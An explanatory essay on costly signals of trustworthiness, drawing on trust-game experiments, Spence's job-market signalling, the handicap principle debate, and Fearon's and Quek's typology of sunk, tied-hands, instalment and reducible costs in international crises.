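# Costly Signals of Trustworthiness When Motives Are Hidden

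## Trusting someone whose motives cannot be seen

A costly signal of trustworthiness is an act by which a person, company or state gives up something of value, such as money, freedom of action or reputation, and so gives others reason to believe that it will not take advantage of them. Examples include a used-car dealer offering a three-year guarantee and a new employee moving house to be near the office. The theory dates from the 1970s, when the economist Michael Spence modelled education as a way for able workers to show employers an ability that employers cannot observe, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that animals advertise their fitness through handicaps, such as a deer's oversized antlers. Researchers have since applied the theory to advertising, bargaining, finance and politics.

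A lender must decide whether to lend before the borrower decides whether to repay, and she cannot see his motives. *Trustworthy by Convention* (Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2012) defines trust by two conditions, and a loan meets both. First, the lender ends up better off than if she had kept her money when the borrower repays, and worse off when he does not. Second, the loan gives the borrower his chance to cheat. In this example, the borrower is the *sender*, the party whose trustworthiness is in question and who acts in view of others. The lender is the *observer*, who must decide whether to trust him. The sender's *type* is his hidden disposition.

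### The trust game

Economists study this situation in the laboratory with the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, describes the design and results. Two strangers, here called the observer and the sender because the sender may send signals, each start with $10. The observer moves first and passes any part of her $10 to the sender, and the experimenters triple that amount. The sender then returns as much as he likes, or nothing. Neither player ever learns who the other was, so reputation, contracts and revenge can play no part.

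If both players care only about money, the sender will keep everything, and the observer, foreseeing this, will pass nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 observers passed something, $5.16 on average, and five passed the full $10. Of the 28 senders whose partners had passed more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or less, and another twelve returned more than their partner had passed. On average, observers lost about 50 cents each, and those who had risked all $10 gained only 20 cents. The game has since become a standard experiment. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

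Because the senders split in this way, we can describe them as two types. An *honest* sender honours trust even when keeping the money would pay better, whereas an *opportunist* betrays it in that case. Two types are a simplification, since real senders return many different amounts, but they are enough to state the observer's problem exactly.

### When trusting pays

Suppose that the sender can only honour trust or betray it, that an honest sender always honours it, and that an opportunist always betrays it. Compared with not trusting at all, the observer gains G if the sender is honest and loses L if he is an opportunist. If p is the probability that he is honest, trusting pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives the trust threshold:

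p > L / (G + L)

If the observer could gain as much as she could lose by trusting someone, she should trust them when they are more likely than not to be honest. If she could lose three times what she could gain, the probability that they are honest must be above 3/4, and this threshold approaches 1 as the possible loss grows.

The payoffs in Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (2013) show how much the prospect of future dealings matters. Observers earned 5 units by not trusting the sender. If they trusted him, they earned 10 when he honoured that trust and lost 10 when he abused it. In a single round, an observer who trusts therefore gains 5 or loses 15 compared with not trusting, so the threshold is 3/4. But some senders stayed for three rounds on average, as long as both sides kept cooperating. An observer who trusted such a sender earned 30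 units on average if he cooperated, 25 more than by not trusting, while the loss from a cheat was still 15. The threshold therefore drops to 15/40, or 0.375.

In one experiment, people wanted better odds than the rule requires before trusting someone. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked 31 observers how likely good treatment would have to be before they gave up a sure $10 for a chance of $15 and a risk of $8. The gain is $5 and the loss $2, so the break-even probability is 2/7, or about 0.29. The average answer was 0.54. Other participants, who faced the same payoffs with a lottery in place of the human partner, required only 0.32. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a harm from betrayal itself, in addition to the lost money. With a gain of $5, a threshold of 0.54 would be the break-even point if the loss were nearly $6, about three times the actual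 loss.

This result may not hold up. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two laboratory studies, with 841 participants in total, that matched the perceived chances of winning in the trust game and the lottery. Participants showed no betrayal aversion and were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. Given the difference in sample size, betrayal aversion is a doubtful basis for predicting what observers will do. The threshold applies either way because it is a standard for judging decisions, not a description of how people make them. An observer who suffers from being betrayed can include that suffering in L.

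### Learning from what the sender does

The threshold says how probable honesty has to be. It does not say how probable honesty is, and for that the observer needs a starting estimate and a way to revise it. Bayes' rule supplies the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that the sender is honest to the probability that he is an opportunist:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

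The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that an honest sender would perform the act, divided by the probability that an opportunist would.

If a population has one honest sender for every four opportunists, the odds that a given sender is honest are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If an observer then sees the sender perform an act that honest senders are six times as likely as opportunists to perform, the odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Counting senders gives the same answer. Among 100 senders, 20 are honest and 80 are opportunists. If 60% of the honest senders and 10% of the opportunists perform the act, then 12 of the 20 senders who perform it are honest, which is 60%.

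That is enough to move an observer from refusal to trust if she could lose as much as she could gain, but not if she could lose three times as much. In that case she needs odds of 3 to 1 in favor of trustworthiness, and starting from odds of 1 to 4, she would need a likelihood ratio of at least 12.

Not performing the act is also evidence. In the same population, 8 honest senders and 72 opportunists did not perform it, so the probability that a sender who holds back is honest falls from 20% to 10%. The size of the drop depends on how common the act is among honest senders. If only 3% of honest senders had performed it, against 0.5% of opportunists, honest senders would still have been six times as likely to perform it, but holding back would barely have lowered the probability that a sender was honest.

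An act's cost matters in this calculation only if it makes opportunists less likely than honest senders to perform the act. If both types are equally likely to perform it, the likelihood ratio is one, and the observer should not change her belief about the sender, however costly the act is.

### Talk, signals and signs

The easiest thing a sender can do is say that he is honest. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages like this, which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains why such messages fail in cases like the trust game. Both types of sender want the observer to trust them. If a statement made trust more likely, both types would make it, so its likelihood ratio would be one and the observer would have no reason to respond to it. In equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), the statement therefore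 has no effect on whether the observer trusts the sender.

The argument depends on all types wanting the same response; when they want different ones, talk can convey information. Sobel's example is an adviser who knows the right level of spending on a public project and would like the decision-maker to spend slightly more. He cannot credibly name the exact figure, because he would overstate it, but he can give a broad range that contains it. The range can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. A person asking for trust is in a worse position, because an opportunist wants to be trusted at least as much as an honest person does.

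Proof is at the opposite extreme from talk. A pianist can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing, because a weaker player couldn't imitate her. People can't prove their motives this way, and most of the evidence an observer has falls between talk and proof.

A *signal* is an act that can change what observers believe about the sender's type, and the sender usually knows that someone will draw conclusions from it. A *sign* also carries information, but the sender either didn't mean to inform anyone or couldn't help giving it off. The same act can be either. *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014) reports an experiment based on this fact. Participants first played a dictator game, in which one person decides alone how much money to give another. They did not know that a trust game would follow, or that their future partners would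 see, with some inaccuracy, how generous they had been. Generosity under these conditions is a sign, but it becomes a signal once people know that partners will see it, because opportunists then have a reason to be generous too.

Signs have an advantage as evidence because people don't produce them to influence an observer. They lose that advantage once people know that observers are looking for them and can alter them.

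### Separating and pooling

How much an observer learns depends on how the types behave in equilibrium. In a *separating* outcome, honest senders and opportunists act differently, so the act fully reveals the sender's type. The observer learns nothing in a *pooling* outcome, where everyone acts alike, and she keeps her starting estimate. Many cases lie in between, with most honest senders and a few opportunists performing the act, as in the example with odds of 6 to 4. A cost can lead the types to act differently if it is higher, relative to the benefit, for the opportunist than for the honest sender.

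Przepiorka and Diekmann tested how far people's signals separate long-term partners from short-term ones in practice. In the fullest of their experiments, with 172 participants in Oxford, some senders would play one round with the observer and others about three, and only the sender knew which. Before the observer decided whether to trust him, the sender could buy a card at any of eleven prices from 0 to 20 units, and she saw what he had paid. A one-round sender got 20 units if he was trusted and cheated, and 5 if he wasn't trusted, so a card above 15 would leave him worse off than buying no card and not being trusted, while a long-term sender could afford one.

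Long-term senders spent more on cards than one-round senders, so spending partly distinguished the two types. The gap was wider where long-term senders made up a quarter of the total than where they made up half. Observers placed more trust in senders who had spent more. But the cards did not raise the overall level of trust, which stayed about the same where long-term senders made up a quarter and fell where they made up half.

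Once some senders buy expensive cards, a cheap card becomes evidence that the sender is less trustworthy. Przepiorka and Diekmann found that observers trusted senders with the cheapest cards less than they trusted senders when there were no cards. Senders had to pay for trust they would otherwise have received for free, and were 3.2 to 6.15 units worse off on average. Observers gained about one unit or less. So a signal can be informative, and observers can be right to heed it, even though senders and observers together would have done better without it.

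### Two senses of trustworthiness

The senders who stayed for three rounds behaved well, but they may not have been honest. A long-term sender could take 20 units by cheating once or earn about 30 by cooperating throughout, so honouring trust paid better. If cheating once paid 35 units, a sender who cared only about money would cheat, however long he had planned to stay. By the definition above, such a sender is an opportunist even when the temptation is 20 units, because he behaves well only when it earns him more.

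Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a person trustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Russell Hardin would, because he thinks trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going and so count the other party's interests among their own. Annette Baier ties trustworthiness to good will. On her account, people can be betrayed only if they relied on another's good will, whereas someone who relies on an alarm clock can only be disappointed when it breaks.

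The usual objection to Hardin is the case of an employer who treats his women employees well only because he likes to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He wants the relationship to last and looks after most of their interests, but few people would call him trustworthy, and the women would not if they knew his motive. An objection to Baier is that people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers wish them well, so good will may not be necessary. An observer with money at stake cares less about how to define trustworthiness than about predicting what the sender will do. A sender with good will and a sender with a long horizon behave alike while the relationship is worth more than the gain from betraying it, but may behave differently when it is not.

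The experiments suggest that both motives are real. Przepiorka and Diekmann's long-term senders honoured trust 82% to 93% of the time, and 33% to 41% of one-round senders did so even though they had nothing to gain by it. Self-interest can also produce good conduct when there are no future dealings to protect. Bigoni and colleagues gave each observer two senders at once and, in one version of the game, penalised a sender who kept the money while the other returned it. Good conduct was almost 30 percentage points higher in that version, although nobody had become kinder. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a market experiment in which employers could track workers' past effort and reserve high wages for those who had worked hard. Employers who had first seen examples of trustworthy workers did this and got high effort until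 the relationships neared their end, when effort fell markedly. One would expect that fall if some of the hard workers had been protecting their future wages. Employers who had first seen examples of untrustworthy workers could track effort in the same way, but they offered only low wages from the start and got much less effort in return.

Even the "good will" in these games is hard to identify. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated a well-known 2004 experiment using an online American sample. Participants who received their money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partner had chosen to give it to them. The original study had found a difference and attributed it to gratitude for being trusted. The new result leaves open whether people were repaying a kindness or would have shared with anyone.

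A signal of one kind of trustworthiness therefore need not be a signal of the other. An expensive card in the Oxford experiment was evidence that the sender would be around for several rounds. A selfish sender with a long horizon had good reason to buy it, while a kind sender with a single round to play had none, since honouring trust would earn him only 10 units. An observer who took the card as a sign of character would have misjudged both. Generosity in a dictator game may be evidence of how a person treats others when he has nothing to gain, but it doesn't show how long he means to stay.

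## When a cost makes a signal believable

In the Oxford experiment, an expensive card was evidence that the sender was long-term, because a one-round sender could not afford it. The general argument goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

### Spence's model of education

An employer has two groups of applicants and cannot tell who belongs to which. Each applicant in the less able group would produce 1 unit of output, and each in the more able group would produce 2. She pays people what she expects them to produce, and she can see how much education each applicant has. In this model, education makes nobody more productive, but it costs less able applicants more in time, money and effort. The cost of y units of education is y for a less able applicant and y/2 for a more able one.

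Suppose she believes that only applicants with at least y* units of education are able. She then offers 2 to anyone who reaches y* and 1 to everyone else. Since only reaching y* raises the wage, everyone chooses either no education or exactly y*. A less able applicant who chose y* would keep 2 − y*, which is less than the basic wage of 1 if y* is greater than 1. An able applicant would keep 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If y* is 1.5, for example, the education that raises an applicant's wage by 1 costs a less able person 1.5 and an able person 0.75.

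After hiring, the employer finds that workers with the education do produce 2 and the others 1. Applicants responded to her beliefs in a way that confirmed those beliefs, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

The same comparison gives two conditions for a signal of trustworthiness. The signal separates honest senders from opportunists if it:

- costs an honest sender less than being trusted is worth to him, and
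- costs an opportunist more than being trusted is worth to him.

A signal can fail even if it costs opportunists more. In one of Spence's examples, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units would cost an able applicant 1.5, more than he would gain from the higher wage, and one unit would cost too little to distinguish him from the less able. Education still costs the less able twice as much, but neither amount falls in the range that would separate the two groups. Home ownership has a similar defect as a signal to lenders, because a house costs so much more than a better loan is worth that nobody would buy one just to get the loan.

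### Trust is worth more to a thief

Both groups in Spence's model gain the same wage rise of 1 from being thought able. Trust is a harder case because an opportunist gains more from being trusted than an honest sender does.

Suppose that being trusted once is worth 10 to an honest sender and 15 to an opportunist, who will steal. Sending a signal costs either of them 12. If the observer trusted anyone who sent it, an opportunist would gain 3 and an honest sender would lose 2, so only opportunists would send it, and the signal would be evidence of dishonesty. The same is true of any cost between 10 and 15. Below 10 both types would send the signal, and above 15 neither would, so no cost that is the same for both types would lead only honest senders to send it.

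One solution is a signal that costs the opportunist more than it costs the honest dealer. A used-car dealer whose cars are sound might expect a guarantee to cost him 8 in repairs, while a dealer who sells bad cars would expect to pay 20. If trust is worth 10 to the honest dealer and 15 to the opportunist, the honest dealer gains 2 by offering the guarantee and the opportunist would lose 5, so only the honest dealer offers it. Because trust is worth one and a half times as much to the opportunist, the guarantee must cost him more than one and a half times as much. If it cost the two dealers 8 and 11, the opportunist would offer it too. Lengthening it would not help, because a guarantee long enough to cost the opportunist more than 15 would cost the honest dealer almost 11, and he would not offer it either.

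The other solution is to make trust worth more to an honest sender than to a thief. Suppose the observer keeps trusting an honest sender for three rounds but drops a thief after one. Being trusted is then worth 30 to the honest sender and still only 15 to the thief. A signal that costs each of them 20 now separates them, because the honest sender gains 10 by sending it and the thief loses 5. A new employee who moves house to be near the office sends this kind of signal. The move costs him about the same whatever his intentions, but he recovers the cost only if he stays.

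The signal could work even if it cost honest senders more than thieves. If it cost honest senders 25 and thieves 18, only honest senders would pay. The types must therefore differ in net cost, which is the cost of the signal minus what the sender gains by sending it, and *differential cost* here always means a difference in net cost. At the uniform price of 20, the net cost is 5 for a thief and minus 10 for an honest sender. This calculation assumes that the thief steals at the first opportunity, since one who waited until the third round would collect 35 and still profit after paying 20.

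### The handicap principle

Biologists came to costly signals through a different puzzle, the peacock's tail. Darwin explained the tail by the preferences of peahens, but he could not say why they would prefer a tail that endangers its owner. Zahavi (1975) suggested in *Mate Selection* that the tail is a test. Long, bright plumes make a peacock easier for predators to see and catch, so a male who has survived with them must be of high quality in other ways. A peahen would do better with an equally good mate who didn't have this burden, but she would have no way to identify him.

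Zahavi applied the idea to warblers, which sing away from cover, and to kittiwakes, which fight for nest sites in the middle of the colony while safe sites elsewhere are empty. He said these were possible interpretations, not proof. In later work he made a stronger claim, the *handicap principle*, which holds that a signal has to be costly to be reliable and that the waste itself makes it believable.

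Many biologists were sceptical until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, supplied a mathematical model. In it, females cannot see a male's quality, so they estimate it from how much he chooses to advertise. Advertising reduces his fitness and a higher estimate raises it. Grafen showed that honest advertising is stable if a little more advertising reduces fitness less for better males, relative to what they gain from a slightly higher estimate.

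In his worked example, a male of quality q who advertises at level a survives with probability q to the power a, where a is at least 1. Raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 64% for a male of quality 0.8, and from 20% to 4% for a male of quality 0.2. The better male breaks even if the extra advertising brings him 25% more mates, but the worse male needs five times as many as before. Better males therefore advertise more, and females can work out a male's quality from how much he advertises.

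In this model, the best males still have the highest fitness after the harm from advertising is counted. A biologist comparing animals in the wild should therefore not expect those with the largest ornaments to have the lowest overall fitness.

Grafen also argued the converse, that if better males advertise more and the arrangement is stable, then the advertising must be honest and costly, and more costly for worse males. He concluded that Zahavi had been right and that "signalling systems require waste to ensure honesty". The handicap principle then became the standard explanation of honest signals in textbooks on animal behaviour, and anthropologists and psychologists used it to explain human generosity and religious ritual.

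### Honest signals can be cheap

The two conditions for separation give a reason to doubt that conclusion. In the one-round example, the signal has to cost an opportunist more than 15, but it only has to cost an honest sender less than 10, so it could cost him nothing. A guarantee is free to a dealer whose cars never break down, and it is still believable if it would ruin a dealer whose cars do. Such a signal stays honest because imitating it would cost an opportunist too much. If it works, opportunists don't imitate it, so no one bears that cost.

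Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed equilibria of Grafen's own game in which the two sides have conflicting interests but signals are honest and cost-free. They did the same for another well-known model, in which chicks beg their parents for food. They concluded that biologists testing the theory should not concentrate on the cost of signals in equilibrium.

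This only seems to contradict Grafen's proof that honest advertising must be costly. Grafen's proof is about the added cost of advertising slightly more, while Lachmann and colleagues considered the total cost of the signal an honest animal sends. That total can be zero even though exaggerating would be costly.

Grafen also used the word "cost" broadly. He discussed an earlier model by Magnus Enquist in which animals can announce that they are strong, at no direct cost, before deciding whether to fight. A weak animal that made the announcement would end up fighting strong ones. Grafen counted this as a cost of the signal, though his critics would call it a cost of lying.

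*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes replacing the handicap principle with *signalling trade-off theory*, which starts from the trade-off each signaller faces. For example, a male may be able to attract more mates only by accepting a higher risk of being eaten. Each male does best at some level of signalling, beyond which the extra mates are not worth the extra risk. If good and bad males face different trade-offs, their best levels differ, and an observer can tell them apart by their signals. If they face the same trade-off, they choose the same level and the observer learns nothing. Signalling involves no waste in this account, because each male signals at the level that is most efficient for him.

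The theory also explains deception, which Zahavi largely ignored. An edible butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a toxic one if the pattern is no harder for it to produce. An animal about to die has little future to protect, so it may signal more strongly than a healthier animal would. A sender about to leave a relationship is in a similar position.

Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should reject the handicap principle completely. Two of them, Penn and Számadó, had already argued for this at length in *The Handicap Principle* (2019). They maintain that Grafen misinterpreted his own model, in which males invest efficiently and differences between males keep them honest. They add that many signals are both honest and costly, but nobody has shown that any signal is honest because it is costly. Several studies of the standard examples, including the peacock's train, have not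 found the large costs that the principle predicts.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, a 2022 study with human participants, compared the two explanations in a signalling game. The experimenters varied whether the signal was costly, free or profitable for a high-quality sender, and separately whether high- and low-quality senders faced different terms. People signalled honestly when the terms differed, even if the signal was free or profitable. Making the signal costly was not enough to produce honesty when both types faced the same terms.

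Számadó is an author of all these criticisms, so they are less independent than they look. But their main point follows from the algebra, so it does not depend on anyone's authority. It also leaves most of the older theory intact. Spence's model and Grafen's equations already contain the difference between types that signalling trade-off theory treats as central, and much of the remaining dispute is about what to call it. The claim that an observer can infer honesty from expense is wrong. In the one-round trust example, an observer who did this would trust exactly the senders who paid 12 in order to rob her.

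Zahavi's claim does hold for signals that cost every sender the same. Such a signal can deter opportunists only if it is also costly for honest senders. In the three-round example, a cost below 15 would not deter thieves, so honest senders must also bear a cost of at least 15. Honest senders can signal at low cost only when the cost depends on the sender's type.

An observer also has to ask what a cost was for. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, separates the cost of getting a message across from the cost of making it believable. Some people spend a lot on cosmetics to look healthy or young, for instance, but the expense doesn't guarantee that they are, since a healthy woman pays as much for lipstick as an unhealthy one. Cronk prefers the term "hard-to-fake" to "costly" for signals that observers can rely on. "Hard-to-fake" also covers signals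 that are almost impossible to imitate at any price, such as fluency in a local dialect.

### Signals of ability and signals of intent

A diploma or a peacock's tail works as a signal of ability because some senders find it harder to produce than others. But trustworthiness is mostly a matter of intent. An opportunist may be just as rich and clever as an honest sender, so an act that only the rich and clever can perform won't distinguish them. A large gift to charity, for example, may show only that the donor has money.

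Intentions therefore have to affect the cost or the benefit of a signal in some other way. Most models rely on future interactions, as in the three-round example, where a sender who means to cooperate expects to gain more from later rounds. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that works in a single encounter. An honest sender in this model has a stake in the observer's welfare and shows it by helping her.

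The sender first decides whether to help, at a cost to himself, and then plays a trust game with the receiver. His stake in her, V, is how much he values a unit gained by her relative to a unit gained by himself. V is 1 if he values both equally, 0 if he is indifferent to her, and negative if he wants her harmed. The stake might come from kinship, a shared enemy or the prospect of working together later. The receiver does not know V.

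In an extended version of the earlier example, each of them gains 10 if he honours her trust. If he betrays it, he gains 15 and she loses 10. A sender with stake V then honours trust when 10 + 10V is greater than 15 − 10V, which means V is above 1/4.

Being trusted is worth 18 to a sender whose stake in the receiver's gains is 0.8, because he gains 10 himself and values her gain of 10 at 8. It is worth 15 to an opportunist who is indifferent to her. A signal that costs every sender the same amount, between 15 and 18, therefore separates the two in a single round, which was impossible when honest senders counted only their own gains. The signal can be a useless gift, because the sender's willingness to bear the cost distinguishes him.

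But a useless gift can exclude trustworthy senders and fail to deter hostile ones. A sender with a stake of 0.3 would honour her trust, but being trusted is worth only 13 to him, so he won't pay 18 for the gift and she won't trust him. A sender who dislikes her may be willing to pay more than an indifferent one. If his stake is −0.5, he values her loss of 10 at 5, so the chance to betray her is worth 20 to him and he will pay the 18.

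Both problems are smaller if the gift is useful to her. Suppose it is worth 10 to her. The sender with a stake of 0.8 then gains another 8 from giving it and would pay up to 26, and the one with a stake of 0.3 would pay up to 16. The hostile sender no longer has a reason to pay more than 15, because the help he gives her cancels out the harm he does later. With these numbers, helping someone is a better signal of good intentions than burning the same amount of money in front of her.

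Barclay and colleagues expect signals of this kind to be most common between people who have an intermediate stake in each other. If the stake is large, the observer will trust without asking for evidence, and if it is very small, the sender will not find the signal worth sending.

Barclay and colleagues developed the model partly to explain how Martu women share food in Australia's Western Desert. The women hunt small animals, cook the meat together and divide it among everyone present, and the best hunters often take home only a small part of their catch. Women who give away a larger proportion of their catch, not just a larger amount, gain a reputation for generosity and find it easier to get good hunting partners. This makes sense if the others are looking for evidence of intent, since a large amount of meat may show only that the hunter is skilled. The Martu case does not test the model,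 because the model was built with it in mind, and Barclay and colleagues leave the model's predictions for others to test.

### Which price do people settle on?

In Spence's example, any level of education from 1 to 2 could separate able applicants from less able ones. A level of 1.1 costs an able applicant 0.55, and a level of 1.9 costs him 0.95. The employer learns the same thing in both cases, so the additional education is wasted. The model doesn't determine which level a market will settle on.

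Spence shows how arbitrary the result can be by imagining men and women who are identical in ability and in what education costs them. Employers might come to expect 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women. Able women would then need over 70% more education than able men to prove the same ability, and the employers' experience would keep confirming their expectations.

In other equilibria, the signal conveys nothing. Suppose that half of all applicants are able, and that the employer regards anyone with less than 0.4 units of education as less able. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, because the average wage of 1.5 makes this worthwhile even for less able applicants, for whom it costs 0.4. The requirement can last indefinitely even though the employer learns nothing from it about who is able. Spence notes that this could happen even if education cost both groups the same.

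Many outcomes are possible because an equilibrium doesn't limit how the observer interprets acts that nobody performs. In the three-round trust example, she might trust only senders who pay 25 and assume that anyone who pays less is a thief. Honest senders would then pay 25, and thieves would pay nothing. Her assumption about someone who pays 16 may be absurd, but nobody pays 16, so nothing she observes contradicts it.

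Sobel's survey describes a way to rule out such assumptions, the *intuitive criterion*, which the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. When the observer sees an unexpected act, she should ask which types could do better by it than they do now if she responded in the way that suited them best. If one type could do better and another could not, she should rule out the type that could not.

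A thief who paid 16 would lose 1 even if she trusted him, so he is better off paying nothing. An honest sender who paid 16 and was trusted would gain 14, compared with 5 when he pays 25. She should therefore conclude that anyone who pays 16 is honest. Once honest senders realise this, they have no reason to pay 25. The same argument rules out any price clearly above 15, so in the only remaining separating outcome, honest senders pay just enough to deter thieves. It also rules out an outcome in which nobody pays and she trusts nobody, since an honest sender could pay 16 and be trusted.

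The criterion doesn't rule out every wasteful custom. Suppose that most senders are honest, that everyone pays 5 and that the receiver trusts everyone who does. Both types would like to be trusted without paying, so if someone stops paying, she can't exclude either type, and the criterion allows her to suspect him. Honest senders may have to keep paying 5 because stopping would look bad.

Sobel also objects that the outcome selected in standard signalling games depends on which types exist but not on how common they are. Suppose that only one in a thousand of Spence's applicants is less able. If nobody bought education, everyone would earn 1.999. That outcome fails the intuitive criterion, because an able applicant could buy a tiny amount of education that would not be worth its cost to a less able one. In the separating outcome that remains, able applicants buy 1 unit and keep only 1.5.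 Nearly everyone gives up a quarter of their income to avoid being mistaken for the one applicant in a thousand who is less able. Sobel finds it more plausible that nobody would signal in this situation, and other economists have proposed criteria that give that result.

To apply the criterion, the observer must also know how much a dishonest sender could gain from betrayal. If thieves could make 18 instead of 15, a payment of 16 would no longer show that the sender was honest.

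## Costs paid now, later, or only on breaking a promise

An applicant in Spence's model has paid for his education before he meets the employer, and he can't get the money back. A dealer who guarantees his cars pays later, and only if they turn out to be faulty. Both acts can be believable signals, but their costs fall at different times and under different conditions. Political scientists have studied these differences closely because governments have to judge each other's threats and promises without a court to enforce them.

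### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. The leader can *sink costs* by spending something at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or *tie his hands* by arranging to suffer later if he breaks the promise. A president who publicly vows to defend an ally ties his hands, because voters may punish him if he backs down. This political punishment is called an *audience cost*.

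A sender who intends to keep his word expects never to incur a tied-hands cost. In Fearon's model, leaders therefore do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands make war more likely. Leaders in the model also never bluff. A determined leader loses nothing by making his threat as binding as possible, so a weaker threat suggests that he is not determined. A bluffer would therefore have to risk the full penalty for backing down.

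Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon treats as a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) suggests that the two kinds of cost are hard to separate. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes backing down less attractive. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

A penalty for betrayal also works differently from a price in the trust game. In the one-round example, being trusted was worth 10 to an honest sender and 15 to an opportunist, so charging both the same price could not separate them. Suppose the sender instead pledges to pay a fine if he betrays the observer. The pledge costs an honest sender nothing. If the fine is 6, an opportunist would earn 9 by betraying her and 10 by behaving well, so he also makes the pledge and keeps it. The observer can safely trust anyone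 who makes the pledge, although she still doesn't know who is honest. If the fine is only 3, the opportunist makes the pledge, betrays her and keeps 12.

The car dealer's guarantee did separate the types, because his cars were already good or bad when he offered it. A penalty reveals a sender's type if that type has already determined the outcome. If he can still choose how to act, a large enough penalty makes him behave well whatever his type, so his behavior doesn't reveal it. An observer who saw the opportunist behave well under a fine of 6 would be wrong to expect the same from him without the fine.

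### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that sunk costs come early whatever the sender does next, whereas tied-hands costs come late and depend on the sender's later actions. Treating timing and dependence separately gives four kinds of cost.

| | Does not depend on what the sender does next | Depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at once | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
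| Sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied-hands cost |

A businessman who buys a possible partner an expensive dinner sinks a cost, because he can't recover the money whether or not he turns out to be reliable. A government that builds storage for its nuclear weapons at an ally's airbase also sinks a cost. Someone who tells all his friends that he will run a marathon ties his hands, much as the president does with his vow, because he faces ridicule only if he drops out.

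An *instalment cost* is a fixed cost that the sender will pay in the future. A tenant who signs a two-year lease takes one on, and so does a government that has to guard and maintain the weapons it keeps abroad. Quek puts the total cost of building special storage at local airbases at $384 million and roughly estimates that maintaining a single base costs $260 million a year, so within a few years the instalments make up most of the signal's cost.

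A *reducible cost* is one that the sender pays at once but can offset later by doing what he said. For example, a tenant pays a deposit, which the landlord returns if the tenant leaves the flat in good order. The employee who moves house to be near the office also pays a reducible cost, which he recovers by staying. A government that threatens war might build bomb shelters or buy weapons in advance. This pays part of the cost of war early or makes war less damaging, so carrying out the threat costs less, but the money is wasted if the government backs down.

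Real acts usually combine several of these costs. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The political scientist Robert Jervis later observed that the blockade could have been a bluff. But sending the ships was partly a sunk cost, and announcing the blockade to the nation tied Kennedy's hands. Keeping the ships there was an instalment cost, and Kennedy warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which was a reducible cost because a war would then do less harm.

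Quek notes that Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties just before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement. Khrushchev had also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an American journalist expected military action in Cuba soon. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to his decision.

Pure sunk costs seem to be rare. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases among the standard examples in the research literature. They argue that a state with money to spend on a signal would rather use it to improve its chances in a war, or to pay some of the costs of war in advance, than waste it.

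### How people judge the four kinds

Quek tested how believable people find each kind of cost in four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in 2017. Every respondent read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible version, for example, X had paid the cost and would get the same value back if it carried out the threat, but nothing if it didn't. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were:

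| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost. This fits Fearon's reasoning about half-hearted signals, since respondents knew that X could have paid more. A cost of 10 raised the score substantially for sunk costs and modestly for tied hands. For instalments, a cost of 10 did better than a cost of 2, but its advantage over a free signal was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised the score at both levels. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe a threat when the sender can recover its money by carrying it out.

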